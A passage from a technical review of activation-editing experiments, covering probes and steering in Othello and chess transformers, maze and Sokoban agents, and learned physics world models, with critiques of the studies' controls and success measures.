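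Late in the game, the network may not need the whole board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which a probe first read every square correctly with the layer at which all the legal moves were first correct. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common toward the end. The moves still sometimes came first when the researchers counted only the squares needed to make each move legal. But edits to the board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for finding moves and that only some of them use its record of the board.

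The two explanations are compatible, since local rules could use a record that stores each square separately. Success on impossible boards doesn't show which is right, because flipping one disc mostly creates lines that are common in real games. A stronger test would create a line that never appeared in training. Edits in the checkerboard game do this and fail, but the simpler explanation there is that the network doesn't record color separately.

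Recent work adds to the evidence that networks represent the board, though this representation is easier to read than to edit. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labeled boards. The features were also similar across models. But Brodjian and colleagues cite work by Hazineh and colleagues in which probes read the board accurately from small Othello networks and from late layers where edits had little effect.

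### What happens after an illegal move

Illegal moves also give the network input that was absent from its training data. Cao and colleagues studied three kinds: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could classify moves as legal or illegal and distinguish the three illegal kinds. The directions for "legal" and "illegal" were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.83.

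The researchers also built a detector that needs no labeled examples of violations. It measures how far the layer-5 activation moves from one turn to the next, compared with what is usual at that stage of a game, and scores a move highly if these steps become shorter after it. A random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was about 76% for moves that trap nothing and 60% for moves onto occupied squares. Using features from one type of sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to about 75%.

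So a broken rule leaves some trace in the activations, which one might not expect under a strict version of the local-rules view. Cao and colleagues leave open whether later layers use this trace. Editing the board does not necessarily produce it, because the input moves are all still legal.

### Deleting a chess piece

Othello-GPT learned from random games, which contain many unusual positions. Networks trained on expert games seem to track the board less reliably. Cao and colleagues describe a test by Vafa and colleagues in which one of these networks predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another, even though both openings led to the same board.

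To test whether a larger set of human games would help, Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million online chess games written as text. Linear probes classified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly. For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and erased it from the network's representation of the board by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece on that square, leaving the game text unchanged. In the 16-layer network, 92.0% of the moves sampled after the edit were legal on the board without the piece, compared with 40.5% with no edit.

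Much of this gain could come from stopping the network from moving the deleted piece. But the edit did more than that in some cases. Only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only with the piece gone, for example because another piece moved onto the empty square.

The edit also had side effects. In one example, a probe showed the remaining pawns less clearly. Choosing the best strength for each position raised the share of legal moves to about 98%, so much of the remaining error came from using the same strength everywhere. When Karvonen edited only one layer of the 8-layer network, the share of legal moves ranged from 7.7% at the first layer to 85.5% at the fifth. The unedited network scored 41.0% on the same test, so editing the first layer was much worse than making no edit and probably left a broken representation.

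Karvonen describes no step for removing positions that the edit makes illegal. This matters more in chess than in Othello, because the set of legal moves after an edit isn't always defined. If the deleted piece is a king, the rules about check no longer apply in the usual way. If it stood between a friendly rook and the enemy king, the opponent is now in check when it isn't their turn, which the rules forbid. Castling also depends on earlier moves, not only on the board. Most deletions probably give ordinary positions, since captures also remove pieces, but the 92% may include some cases with no agreed set of legal moves.

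In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) conclude that the board a probe reads has no causal role in the predictions of most of their chess networks. They trained 24 networks and had programs play legal moves against them to see whether they would reply illegally. Every network did at least once. One program chose the moves that made a board probe most inaccurate, which should cause many illegal replies if the network relies on the board that the probe reads. Against a standard network trained on 10 million random games, this program provoked an illegal reply 54.1% of the time, less often than a program that played random moves (67.3%). A program that directly maximized the probability of an illegal reply succeeded 97.2% of the time.

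This need not contradict Karvonen's result, because their probes read the final layer, where Karvonen's edit did almost nothing (42.5% legal moves, against 41.0% with no edit). A network could use a record of the board in its middle layers and still have a readable trace of it in the final layer that it no longer uses. If so, an edit's success may depend as much on which layer is edited as on whether the position is possible.

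### Adding and removing connections in a maze

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) describes edits to two transformers, Stan and Terry, that receive a maze as text and output the shortest path. The models learned by predicting the text of solved mazes, whereas the mouse-and-cheese agent learned from rewards. The text lists each pair of connected neighboring squares, with a semicolon after each pair, and then gives the start and the target. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%.

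After the first layer, the activation at each semicolon records the connection just listed. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break these activations into features, then looked for those that indicated each connection. Terry had one feature per connection, while Stan used two, one for the particular connection and a general one that appeared at semicolons. This may explain why earlier edits with linear probes had failed on networks like Stan, since moving along a probe's single direction would change both features.

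Spies and colleagues added a connection by raising its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had seen in a small sample. They removed a connection by setting its feature to zero. They tested each connection on 200 examples and counted an edit as successful when the network's path fitted the altered maze. Adding connections worked more often than removing them.

The training mazes had no loops. In a fully connected maze without loops, exactly one route joins any two squares, so adding a connection between two neighbors gives them a second route and creates a loop. A 5×5 maze of this kind, for instance, has 24 connections, and adding a 25th always makes a loop. The network may then have to choose between two routes, which never happened in training. Some training mazes were only sparsely connected, and in those a new connection could join two separate parts without making a loop.

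Removing any connection from a fully connected, loop-free maze cuts it in two, so the removal tests started from text that already contained an extra connection. All of them failed for Stan, but Stan could not handle the longer text even before the edit, so these failures don't show whether removal works. Only Terry's results therefore allow a comparison of adding and removing. Spies and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Later layers may also recover a removed connection from the names of its two squares, which are still in the text.

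When the researchers edited Stan's activations to add a connection, its path followed the new connection in 35% of cases, although Stan failed when the text described mazes with that many connections. Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the input, so it has no trained vectors for the extra positions in a text longer than those in training. The edit avoids this problem because it adds a connection without lengthening the text.

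Here the edited activation was more useful to the network than the one a real input would produce. Stan fails when given the real text, so matching the real activations, which is usually a sensible aim for an edit, would have been the wrong aim. The result also shows that a network can fail on an input for reasons unrelated to the situation the input describes. Testing Stan on text alone might have suggested that it could not use an extra connection at all.

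In an appendix, Spies and colleagues repeated the additions with every feature set to a fixed value of 10. This was mostly less effective, and they conclude that the networks are sensitive to the size of a feature. The reason may be that 10 is far above a feature's natural range in one network but within it in another. For the connection between squares (4,4) and (4,5), the highest natural value they show is about 4.7 in Terry, less than half the fixed value, and 12.0 in Stan.

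## Conflicting location codes in maze and Sokoban agents

A location is harder to edit when a network stores several copies of it. The mouse-and-cheese network has at least eleven copies of the cheese's location, so an edit to one can leave the others encoding a different location. Networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban also store their planned moves redundantly, and researchers have worked out in some detail how one of these networks resolves conflicts between the copies.

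### A false cheese alongside a real one

Even without an edit, the mouse doesn't always go to the cheese. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at what they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It was less likely to reach the cheese when it was far from the decision square, either in steps or in a straight line. An edit that targets a distant square may therefore fail to attract the mouse for the same reason that real cheese there would.

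The researchers chose a strength of +5.5 for the channel 55 edit by trying several values on a single maze. With this edit, the mouse often walked to the edited spot and ignored the real cheese. In a blog post on the same experiments, Mini and colleagues write that the edit works reliably for targets in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere.

If the real cheese is in the maze, this edit adds a false location without removing the true one, so channel 55 has two peaks. The network was never trained on mazes with two pieces of cheese. When the edit succeeds, the single false signal must outweigh the true ones. A failure is harder to interpret because later layers could still be using the true location.

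To measure the effect without this conflict, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and aimed the edit at each open square in turn. They scored each target by its normalized path probability:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step i of the shortest route to the target, so P is an average probability per step. On 13×13 mazes, the mean over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set a value of +1.0 in all eleven channels. This difference compounds over a route. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a mistake 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. A mouse that pauses or takes a wrong turn can still reach the target, so these percentages are not success rates.

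Even without an edit, the average probability is high for squares near the route to the top-right corner and falls with distance from that route. Editing seven of the channels raised it at every distance, so the edits do more than exploit the mouse's habit of going to the corner. Placing real cheese on the target square worked even better than the edit.

### Missing circuits or unnatural values

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also has cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. They argue that if it didn't, writing a location into those channels should work about as well as putting cheese at that location.

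This assumes that the edit encodes the location as real cheese would, which is doubtful. The researchers chose +1.0 because it redirected the mouse well, not because real cheese produces that value in every channel. Each channel also has only 16×16 positions for a game board of 25×25 squares, so real cheese may fall between two positions and raise the activation at both, whereas the edit raises it at only one.

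It is unclear whether the shortfall comes from location information outside the eleven channels or from unnatural values inside them. The two explanations overlap. If other channels also track the cheese, they still encoded its absence during these tests, so the edited network held a contradictory code. Editing several channels worked better than editing channel 55 alone, even when the single edit was larger. The single edit was therefore not simply too weak, but this result fits both explanations.

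An experiment could show whether the hand-written values were at fault or the missing information is in other channels. It would use two mazes that are identical except that one has cheese on the target square and the other has none. At every step, it would run the network on both mazes with the mouse in the same place, and copy only the eleven cheese channels from the run with cheese into the run without it. If the mouse does as well as it does with real cheese, the hand-written values were at fault. If it does no better than it did with those values, the missing information is in other channels. Copying the other 117 channels instead would show whether they can guide the mouse without the eleven.

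Mini and colleagues ran a related test, which they call resampling, on 200 mazes that contained cheese. They replaced the eleven channels with values from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Both conditions mix channels from two mazes, but only the first changes the cheese's recorded location, so most of the 40% seems to come from the new location. The other 60% are not necessarily failures, because moving the real cheese wouldn't always change the decision either, for example if both locations lie along the same branch.

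The result was less clear on a finer measure, the average change in action probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes. Resampling the cheese channels changed the probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it matched. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. So the effect of location is specific to the cheese channels, but much of the change remains when the location matches. The channels may carry other information about the maze, or later layers may respond to the mismatch between mazes.

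The random-location condition may also have given the network conflicting locations. Mini and colleagues describe drawing a new maze for each channel, so the eleven channels could have encoded up to eleven different locations. A network that relies on the channels agreeing would respond less to this mixture than to a single new location encoded in all of them.

When the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top-right corner instead. The mouse often ignores distant cheese, so the network may have decoded the new location without this changing the mouse's path. But the mouse also tends to go to the top right when there is no cheese, so the same result could occur if the edit had made the cheese's location undecodable. Sensible behavior after a failed edit therefore doesn't show that later layers could decode the edited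 location.

### Why subtracting the cheese works and adding it doesn't

Mini and colleagues tested the cheese vector (the activation with cheese minus the activation without it) in 100 mazes. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect on that choice. Using other magnitudes made no appreciable difference.

On the starting square, subtracting the vector from the activation with cheese, *h*₁, gives *h*₀, the natural activation of the same maze without cheese. Adding it gives 2*h*₁ − *h*₀. If a value is 3 with cheese and 0 without, adding the vector raises it to 6, which real cheese in that position would not produce.

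The addition may fail because the vector adds cheese where the network already records cheese. Later layers may respond to whether cheese is there and not to how strong the signal is, at least above some level. This explanation is simpler than an off-manifold result breaking the representation, which should have made the mouse worse at finding the cheese. The mouse turned toward the cheese as often as before. A more informative test would add the vector to the activation for a maze without cheese. With the mouse on its starting square, this would give exactly the activation for a maze that has cheese.

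A second vector shows the same asymmetry. Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that its open path reached the extreme top-right corner. The appendix describes the "top-right vector" as the altered maze's activation minus the original's. Adding it drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it did not push the mouse away. By this description, the successful edit is again the one that produces a real maze's activation on the starting square. The match is only approximate at the decision squares, where the researchers measured the effect, because the mouse had moved by then.

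The cheese vector also seems to change where the network records cheese rather than how strongly it pursues cheese. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. If the vector encoded a general desire for cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was.

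### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one move can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8×8 squares.

Researchers have studied a recurrent network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which learns Sokoban by reinforcement learning. It runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries activations over from one move to the next. An edit can therefore affect later moves even after the researcher stops making it, though each new picture of the board may correct its effect. The activations keep the layout of the board, with 32 channels per layer at each square.

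In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained two linear probes to read plans from these activations. For each square, one predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or that the agent never will. The other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or that it never will. Across the whole board, these predictions form arrows that usually trace routes from boxes to targets. The activations therefore encode future movements, unlike the cheese channels, which encode the cheese's current position.

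To edit a plan, the researchers added a probe's vector for the desired answer to the activation at the chosen square. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They added the vector for "never" at every square of the short route, at every step. They also added the vector for a direction at the start of the long route until the agent or box had moved along it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

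As a control, Bush and colleagues repeated the edits with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five probes.

| Edited plan | Layer | Trained probe | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 |
| Agent's path | 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 |
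| Box's route | 1 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| Box's route | 2 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| Box's route | 3 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their large deviations show that some did far better than others. These levels have only two sensible routes, so any disturbance that makes the agent avoid the short one can count as a success. In layer 1, the edit to the box's route succeeded 56.2% of the time, but random vectors achieved more than half that rate, so the 56.2% is not strong evidence on its own that the vectors used in the edit represent the agent's plan. The clearest evidence comes from layer 3, where the edit to the box's route succeeded 80.6% of the time and the random version almost never did.

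In Bush and colleagues' examples, the directional edit covered only the first square of a route, but the network filled in the rest, and after four steps the probe decoded a complete long route. This suggests that later computation used the edit as part of a plan, since an edit that only changed the next action would not explain the added squares.

In another 200 levels, the edits helped the agent. Each has a box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The unedited agent made this mistake every time unless the researchers forced it to wait a few steps before moving, which gave the network more time to compute.

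The researchers then wrote into the plan that the agent would step onto the target at the entrance, which conflicts with pushing a box there. At layer 2, this edit often led the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. Directly editing the box's route did no better than random vectors at layer 2 but worked well at layer 3. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3.

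So a contradictory code doesn't always break the Sokoban network. Conflicts also arise without edits. In several examples, the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then changed the route of one. It had to resolve competing plans to solve its ordinary levels, whereas the mouse never saw a maze with two pieces of cheese in training.

### When the agent drops an imposed route

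Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, edited plans in another DRC network. They worked with difficult standard levels and changed the planned direction at a single square. Their probes also predict a direction for each square, but read all three layers at once. The edit makes the smallest change that raises the probe's reading for a direction *p* to at least a chosen value α:

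*h*′ = *h* + (*p*/‖*p*‖²) · max(0, α − *h*·*p*)

The edit raises the reading *h*·*p* to α if it is below α and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The researchers also set the readings for the other directions to zero.

Edits to a box's direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, and edits to the agent's direction in only 7.1%. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the network seemed to avoid pushing a box where it would get stuck. They therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked. This raised the rates to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

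Repeated attempts alone could explain both increases, so the higher rates don't show that the network was avoiding bad moves. Three independent attempts that each succeed 49.3% of the time would produce at least one success in 87% of cases. For the agent's direction, the same calculation gives about 20%. Comparing edits of equal size that do and don't leave a box stuck would provide better evidence.

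In a nearly empty level, the researchers imposed a roundabout route on a box for the first four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped editing, the agent abandoned the rest of that route and took a shorter one to the target. They report that the agent usually does this after they stop imposing a poor plan.

The agent delivered the box by a better route than the one in the edited plan, which would count as a failure if we only asked whether it kept to that plan. A broken representation would more likely lead to wandering or a stuck box. An agent whose goal is to get boxes onto targets should abandon a poor route, so ignoring the edit is some evidence that it has this goal. The edit changed the planned route but not the target's location. Moving the recorded location of the cheese is different, because a cheese-seeking mouse should then go somewhere else.

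Another explanation, from Taufeeque and colleagues, is that contradictory activations may have made the network malfunction. Their edits changed activations only at the current square of a box, target or agent, so activations at other squares may still have encoded the old plan. This could explain why some edits had no effect. It explains the nearly empty level less well, because the agent followed the edit while it lasted and then moved efficiently.

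An edit can also remove a conflict. In a level with two equally good routes, the unedited agent took three steps right, returned to the start and then went left. When the researchers wrote one route into its plan on the first step, it followed that route without turning back.

### How the network settles a conflict

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, explains much of this behavior. It shows that many of the network's channels can be read without a probe. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that the agent will push a box right from there. Of the 96 channels, 59 are "path channels", which store planned movements of boxes or the agent. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for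 the other 37 channels.

Editing the channels directly worked better than editing along a probe's direction when any successful alternative was counted. The success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's movements and from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes, though the difference for boxes is within the margin of error. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes also drew on channels that merely correlate with the plan. An edit along a probe's direction would change those channels too.

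The highest rate, 99.7%, came from editing channels that hold only the next move, just before the network's output. This is weak evidence about the network's goals, because an edit so close to the output can determine the move regardless of the goal.

The redundancy helps this network plan, because each operation can pass information only one square across the board. Copies in several layers let a plan spread several squares before the next move. Some copies also cover different times. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a short-term channel stores the next push and a long-term channel stores the later one. Two directions at one square therefore don't always contradict each other, and an edit that makes every channel agree could erase a valid part of the plan.

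Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so conflicts between them are settled in favor of the strongest. In a level with two equally good routes, a slightly stronger signal for one route eliminated the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. This suggests why an agent might drop an imposed route once the edit stops. The edit was keeping one direction strong, and without it a competing route can take over.

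The network can also discard routes that lead into walls. It builds plans forward from boxes and backward from targets, and a wall produces negative values that travel back along the route and weaken it. When the researchers made these values positive on a 20×20 level, the network planned a route straight through the wall. The edit had disabled the signal that the network uses to reject impossible routes, but someone who saw only the resulting failure might have concluded that the network had no goal of reaching the target.

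Knowing this mechanism also let researchers test more directly whether the agent values short routes. It usually takes them, and each move reduced its reward by 0.1 points during training. The researchers set up a level with a 7-step and a 13-step route to the same target. Before the agent moved, they wrote most of both routes into its activations, leaving two squares of each to fill in. The agent chose the longer route. When they left three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter one unfilled, it chose the shorter.

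Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network favors whichever route it completes first, regardless of total length. In ordinary play this is usually the shortest route, because plans grow one square at a time. Ordinary play probably doesn't produce two nearly finished routes at the start of a level, so the edit may have been off-manifold. But the network still completed a valid route in both versions, and its choice changed when one route needed an extra square, which would be hard to explain if the edit had broken its plan. However, both versions used the same single level. When both routes had two squares left, the longer one won because its signal was stronger on arrival, so the order of completion is not the only factor.

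## Edits to learned world models checked against a simulator

A learned world model is a network that predicts how a scene will unfold. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, describe a common kind. One part of the network turns observations into a hidden state *z*, and another part predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the action taken, *a*:

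*z*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

By feeding each prediction back in, the network can predict many steps without further observations.

A researcher has to assume a goal to say what the mouse should do after an edit, but a world model's prediction has a correct answer without one. If an edit gives an object a new velocity, physics determines where the object goes. When a simulator generated the training scenes, a researcher can save its state, change one variable and run it forward to get the exact trajectory, even if training never contained that situation. Resani and Shi (2026) replayed saved states this way in *Do-JEPA* and got identical results each time.

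But the network's prediction can be wrong even without an edit. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three well-known world models on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. When the models learned from images, their predictions for the cart and pole diverged from the true trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. A fair test of an edit therefore has to separate the edit's effect from these errors.

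### One edit, twelve predictions

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, checked edits to a learned world model against a simulator. (This is a separate study from *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, whose authors have the same surnames.) Two discs move in a square arena and bounce off the walls and each other. The network receives slightly noisy positions and velocities for both discs and keeps a hidden state of 192 numbers. In the main test, it sees steps 0 to 4 and step 7. The researchers edit the hidden state once, at step 7, and the network then predicts twelve more steps unaided.

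Each edit is meant to change one velocity component of one disc by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264 in either direction. The new velocity is ordinary in itself, but a disc can't change velocity without hitting something, so the new state usually contradicts the network's earlier inputs.

The researchers first gave the network the altered velocity as an observation at step 7. Its predictions passed their tests, so the network could predict the altered scene when it received the change in the normal way. This also gave them a hidden state to aim for. For each network, they collected 1,024 differences between the hidden state with the altered observation (the counterfactual state) and the one without it (the factual state):

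Δ*z* = *z*(counterfactual) − *z*(factual)

Adding the full difference would reproduce the counterfactual state exactly. To find out how much of the difference the network needs, Liu and Chen used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the differences' total squared length. They kept the first *r* directions as the columns of a matrix *U*, where *r* is the rank of the edit.

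They then fitted a linear map that turns a request into an edit. Its input is twelve numbers, four for the requested change in each velocity component and eight for the discs' current positions and velocities. Its output is *r* coefficients *c*, one for each direction, and the edited state is

*z*′ = *z* + *Uc*

The map is never given the counterfactual hidden state of the scene it edits. Its edit only approximates the full difference between the original and counterfactual states, so the result might not be a state that any observation would produce.

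### Four directions are enough for velocity

Liu and Chen tried ranks 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32 on three networks. A scene passed if the edited velocity, the other variables and the later trajectory were close enough to the simulator's, and the motion obeyed the simulator's physics. A network passed if at least 80% of scenes with collisions and at least 80% of scenes without them passed, and its median errors and controls were acceptable. The rule was to choose the smallest rank at which two of the three networks passed, which was 4.

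This number is plausible because a request can change four velocity components. If changing a given component always moved the hidden state along one fixed direction, four directions would be exactly enough. But the researchers don't assign a physical meaning to the individual directions, and the network's later computation isn't confined to them. In a linear approximation, about 97% to 98% of the edit's effect had spread to the rest of the hidden state after one step.

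They then froze the procedure and trained three new networks from scratch. Each network got its own directions and map, but nobody could retune the method. Again, two of the three had to pass.

| New network | Scenes passed, no collision | Scenes passed, collision in the unedited run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The third network failed on the scenes without collisions. The limit on trajectory error was about half as large for those scenes (0.29, compared with 0.55 with collisions), so the tests in the two columns weren't equally difficult.

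The pass rates also overstate how well the edits work, because under the published limits a run with no edit would pass for the two smaller velocity changes in a scene without collisions, unless the network's own errors made it fail. Only the largest change clearly exceeds the limits. The controls are therefore more informative. Random vectors of the same length failed in all three new networks, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or made at the wrong time also failed to produce the intended result. The directions and map fitted at step 7 also worked at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, under the same two-of-three rule.

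### Position edits that no control could fail

Liu and Chen also tried to move a disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 without changing its velocity. At every size, all three networks passed the basic trajectory test with the edit, but they also passed with a random vector of the same length and with no edit. None passed the check that compared the edit with one aimed at the wrong disc. The researchers conclude that a good trajectory is not evidence of a targeted edit when the controls do equally well. They add that the network may still record position and that another position edit might succeed.

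The error limits suggest a more specific reason for the failure. The position edits may have worked, but this test could hardly have shown it. The researchers divide each error by a typical spread, which for positions is between 0.56 and 0.69. Ignoring even the largest shift therefore gives an error of at most 0.36, while the velocity tests allowed an error of 0.39 or more in the edited variable. If the position tests used similar limits, a prediction that ignored the shift would pass. The shift also stays the same size until something collides, whereas a velocity change of 0.264 moves a disc by 0.79 over the twelve steps.

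One remedy is to score the change an edit causes. In *FORCE*, Sood and Lee (2026) subtract the unedited prediction from the edited one, do the same with the simulator's trajectories, and measure how well the directions of the two changes agree. An edit with no effect scores 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. Their simulated videos contain four moving objects, some joined by springs, and the edits remove, change, transfer or add a spring. For three of these four kinds of edit, the network's ordinary prediction error was four to eleven times the true effect of the edit, so comparing only the final positions would barely have detected the edit.

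The edits scored between 0.19 and 0.37 when the network worked from video, and between 0.57 and 0.85 when it learned from exact positions. The poor results from video therefore came mostly from errors in locating the objects, not from the editing method. In a test with artificial noise, the learned physics stopped being useful when position errors reached about 1.7 pixels, and the video network's errors averaged 3.8 pixels.

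Sood and Lee designed their network for editing. It keeps an explicit record for each pair of objects, and this record stays fixed during the prediction. When they let the network recompute the record at every step, the edit that removed a spring lost 80% of its score within ten steps. Othello-GPT similarly restored a disc's original color after a single edit.

### Training with and without altered trajectories

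The networks in the main velocity tests were trained on equal numbers of ordinary trajectories and trajectories with a sudden change in one velocity component. To find out how much the altered trajectories mattered, Liu and Chen compared these networks with networks trained only on ordinary trajectories and with networks whose training also included changes to both components of one disc's velocity. All three groups trained on the same number of trajectories.

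The test changed both components. The middle columns below give the results when the network received the change as an observation. The last column gives the results when the researchers edited the hidden state on 101 held-out scenes, using directions and a map fitted only to single-component changes. The figures are medians over three networks.

| Training trajectories | Scenes passed, change observed | Error at the last step | Scenes passed, rank-4 edit |
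|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 88.1% | 0.179 | Not tested |
| Ordinary and one-component changes | 95.7% | 0.130 | 90.1% |
| Ordinary, one- and two-component changes | 96.1% | 0.050 | 98.0% |

Networks that had never seen a disc change velocity without a collision still handled such changes in most scenes, though their final error was more than three times that of the networks trained on them. One likely reason is that the observation includes the new velocity, so the network can use it even though it contradicts the earlier steps.

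This result doesn't show whether an activation edit would work in a network trained only on ordinary trajectories, because the researchers tested the rank-4 edits only in the other two groups. The second row is better evidence about edits. The edit passed in 90.1% of scenes, although neither the training data nor the fitted map included a two-component change. Edits in the wrong direction or to the wrong disc again did not reproduce the effect.

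Training on more kinds of change also made the hidden states more additive, meaning that the response to a two-component change was closer to the sum of the responses to each component. The median mismatch was 0.858, 0.624 and 0.495 in the three groups, where zero is exact addition. Not every network followed this order, but the trend suggests that whether parts of a world state can be edited separately depends partly on which combinations appeared in training.

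How training uses the altered trajectories may also matter. Resani and Shi ran a simulator twice from the same saved state with different actions, and trained a world model to predict the difference between the two futures. The model's error in predicting the effects of actions was 28.4% lower than when a model received the same trajectories as separate examples. They did not edit activations, so it is unknown whether this training also makes edits easier.

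### Changed predictions in Breakout

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models built to train reinforcement-learning agents on Atari games. Linear probes could recover the positions of the ball and paddle from both models. In Breakout, the probe for the paddle in IRIS was almost perfect, while the one for the ball's horizontal position explained about 85% of the variation.

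Zhang edits one middle layer of IRIS on Breakout. Each edit adds a steering vector of magnitude α along a probe's direction. As α grew, the predictions moved further from the unedited ones, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the ball and the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the network uses these directions.

Zhang's evidence is limited because the study measures how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball or paddle appeared in the intended place. Adding a larger vector in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no random directions for comparison. Paddle edits changed the predictions about 16 times as much as ball edits at α = 40, but this doesn't establish Zhang's suggestion that the network relies more on the paddle, because the same α may move the paddle much farther than the ball. Running the game from the altered position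 would provide a correct outcome to compare with the predictions.

### The arm moves but the block doesn't

Ori Kabeli's *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model* describes an informal experiment with a similar gap. The experiment uses the network from *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which turns each image into 192 numbers and learns to predict the numbers for the next image. In the task, Push-T, a round arm pushes a T-shaped block toward a target position.

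Kabeli tried steering vectors, patching and sparse autoencoders on ten frames, and checked the results with small networks that read the positions from the edited state. Steering could move the arm by 60 to 340 pixels and leave the rest of the scene coherent. No method moved the block without moving the arm nearly as much. Kabeli attributes this to the training data, in which the block moves only when the arm pushes it, and concludes that no edit to the trained network could separate the two movements.

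Correlated training data can keep a network from representing physical properties separately. *DSReg* describes how a world model's hidden state may contain all the information about a scene while every learned variable mixes several physical ones. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports on 4,260 models trained to give each property of an image its own variable, and finds that existing methods failed to separate properties that were correlated in training. The extreme case is the checkerboard version of Othello, where the network probably keeps no separate record of color.

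Separate edits may still be possible when properties are correlated. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out that variables can't be statistically independent if the properties they encode are correlated, and proposes a weaker condition that takes the correlation into account. In the 2020 study, a few labels were enough to realign mixed variables after training. A newer method, in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80 on one measure of separation when its developers added correlations to the training data.

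The block is also far from the extreme case. It never moves alone, but the part of the network that Kabeli edited processes one image at a time, so the relevant factor is which positions occur together, and the arm can be in many places while the block stays still. Maes and colleagues' linear probe read the block's position slightly more accurately than the arm's (correlations of 0.986 and 0.974 with the true positions).

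The shape of the representation is another possible explanation. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) used the simulator to redraw 4,000 Push-T scenes, each with only one variable changed. Moving the arm shifted the hidden state along a nearly straight line, while moving the block shifted it along a curve, so adding a fixed direction should work better for the arm. The curve would not explain why patching also failed, since patching doesn't assume a straight line. That failure could be due to donor images that differ in both the arm's and the block's position.

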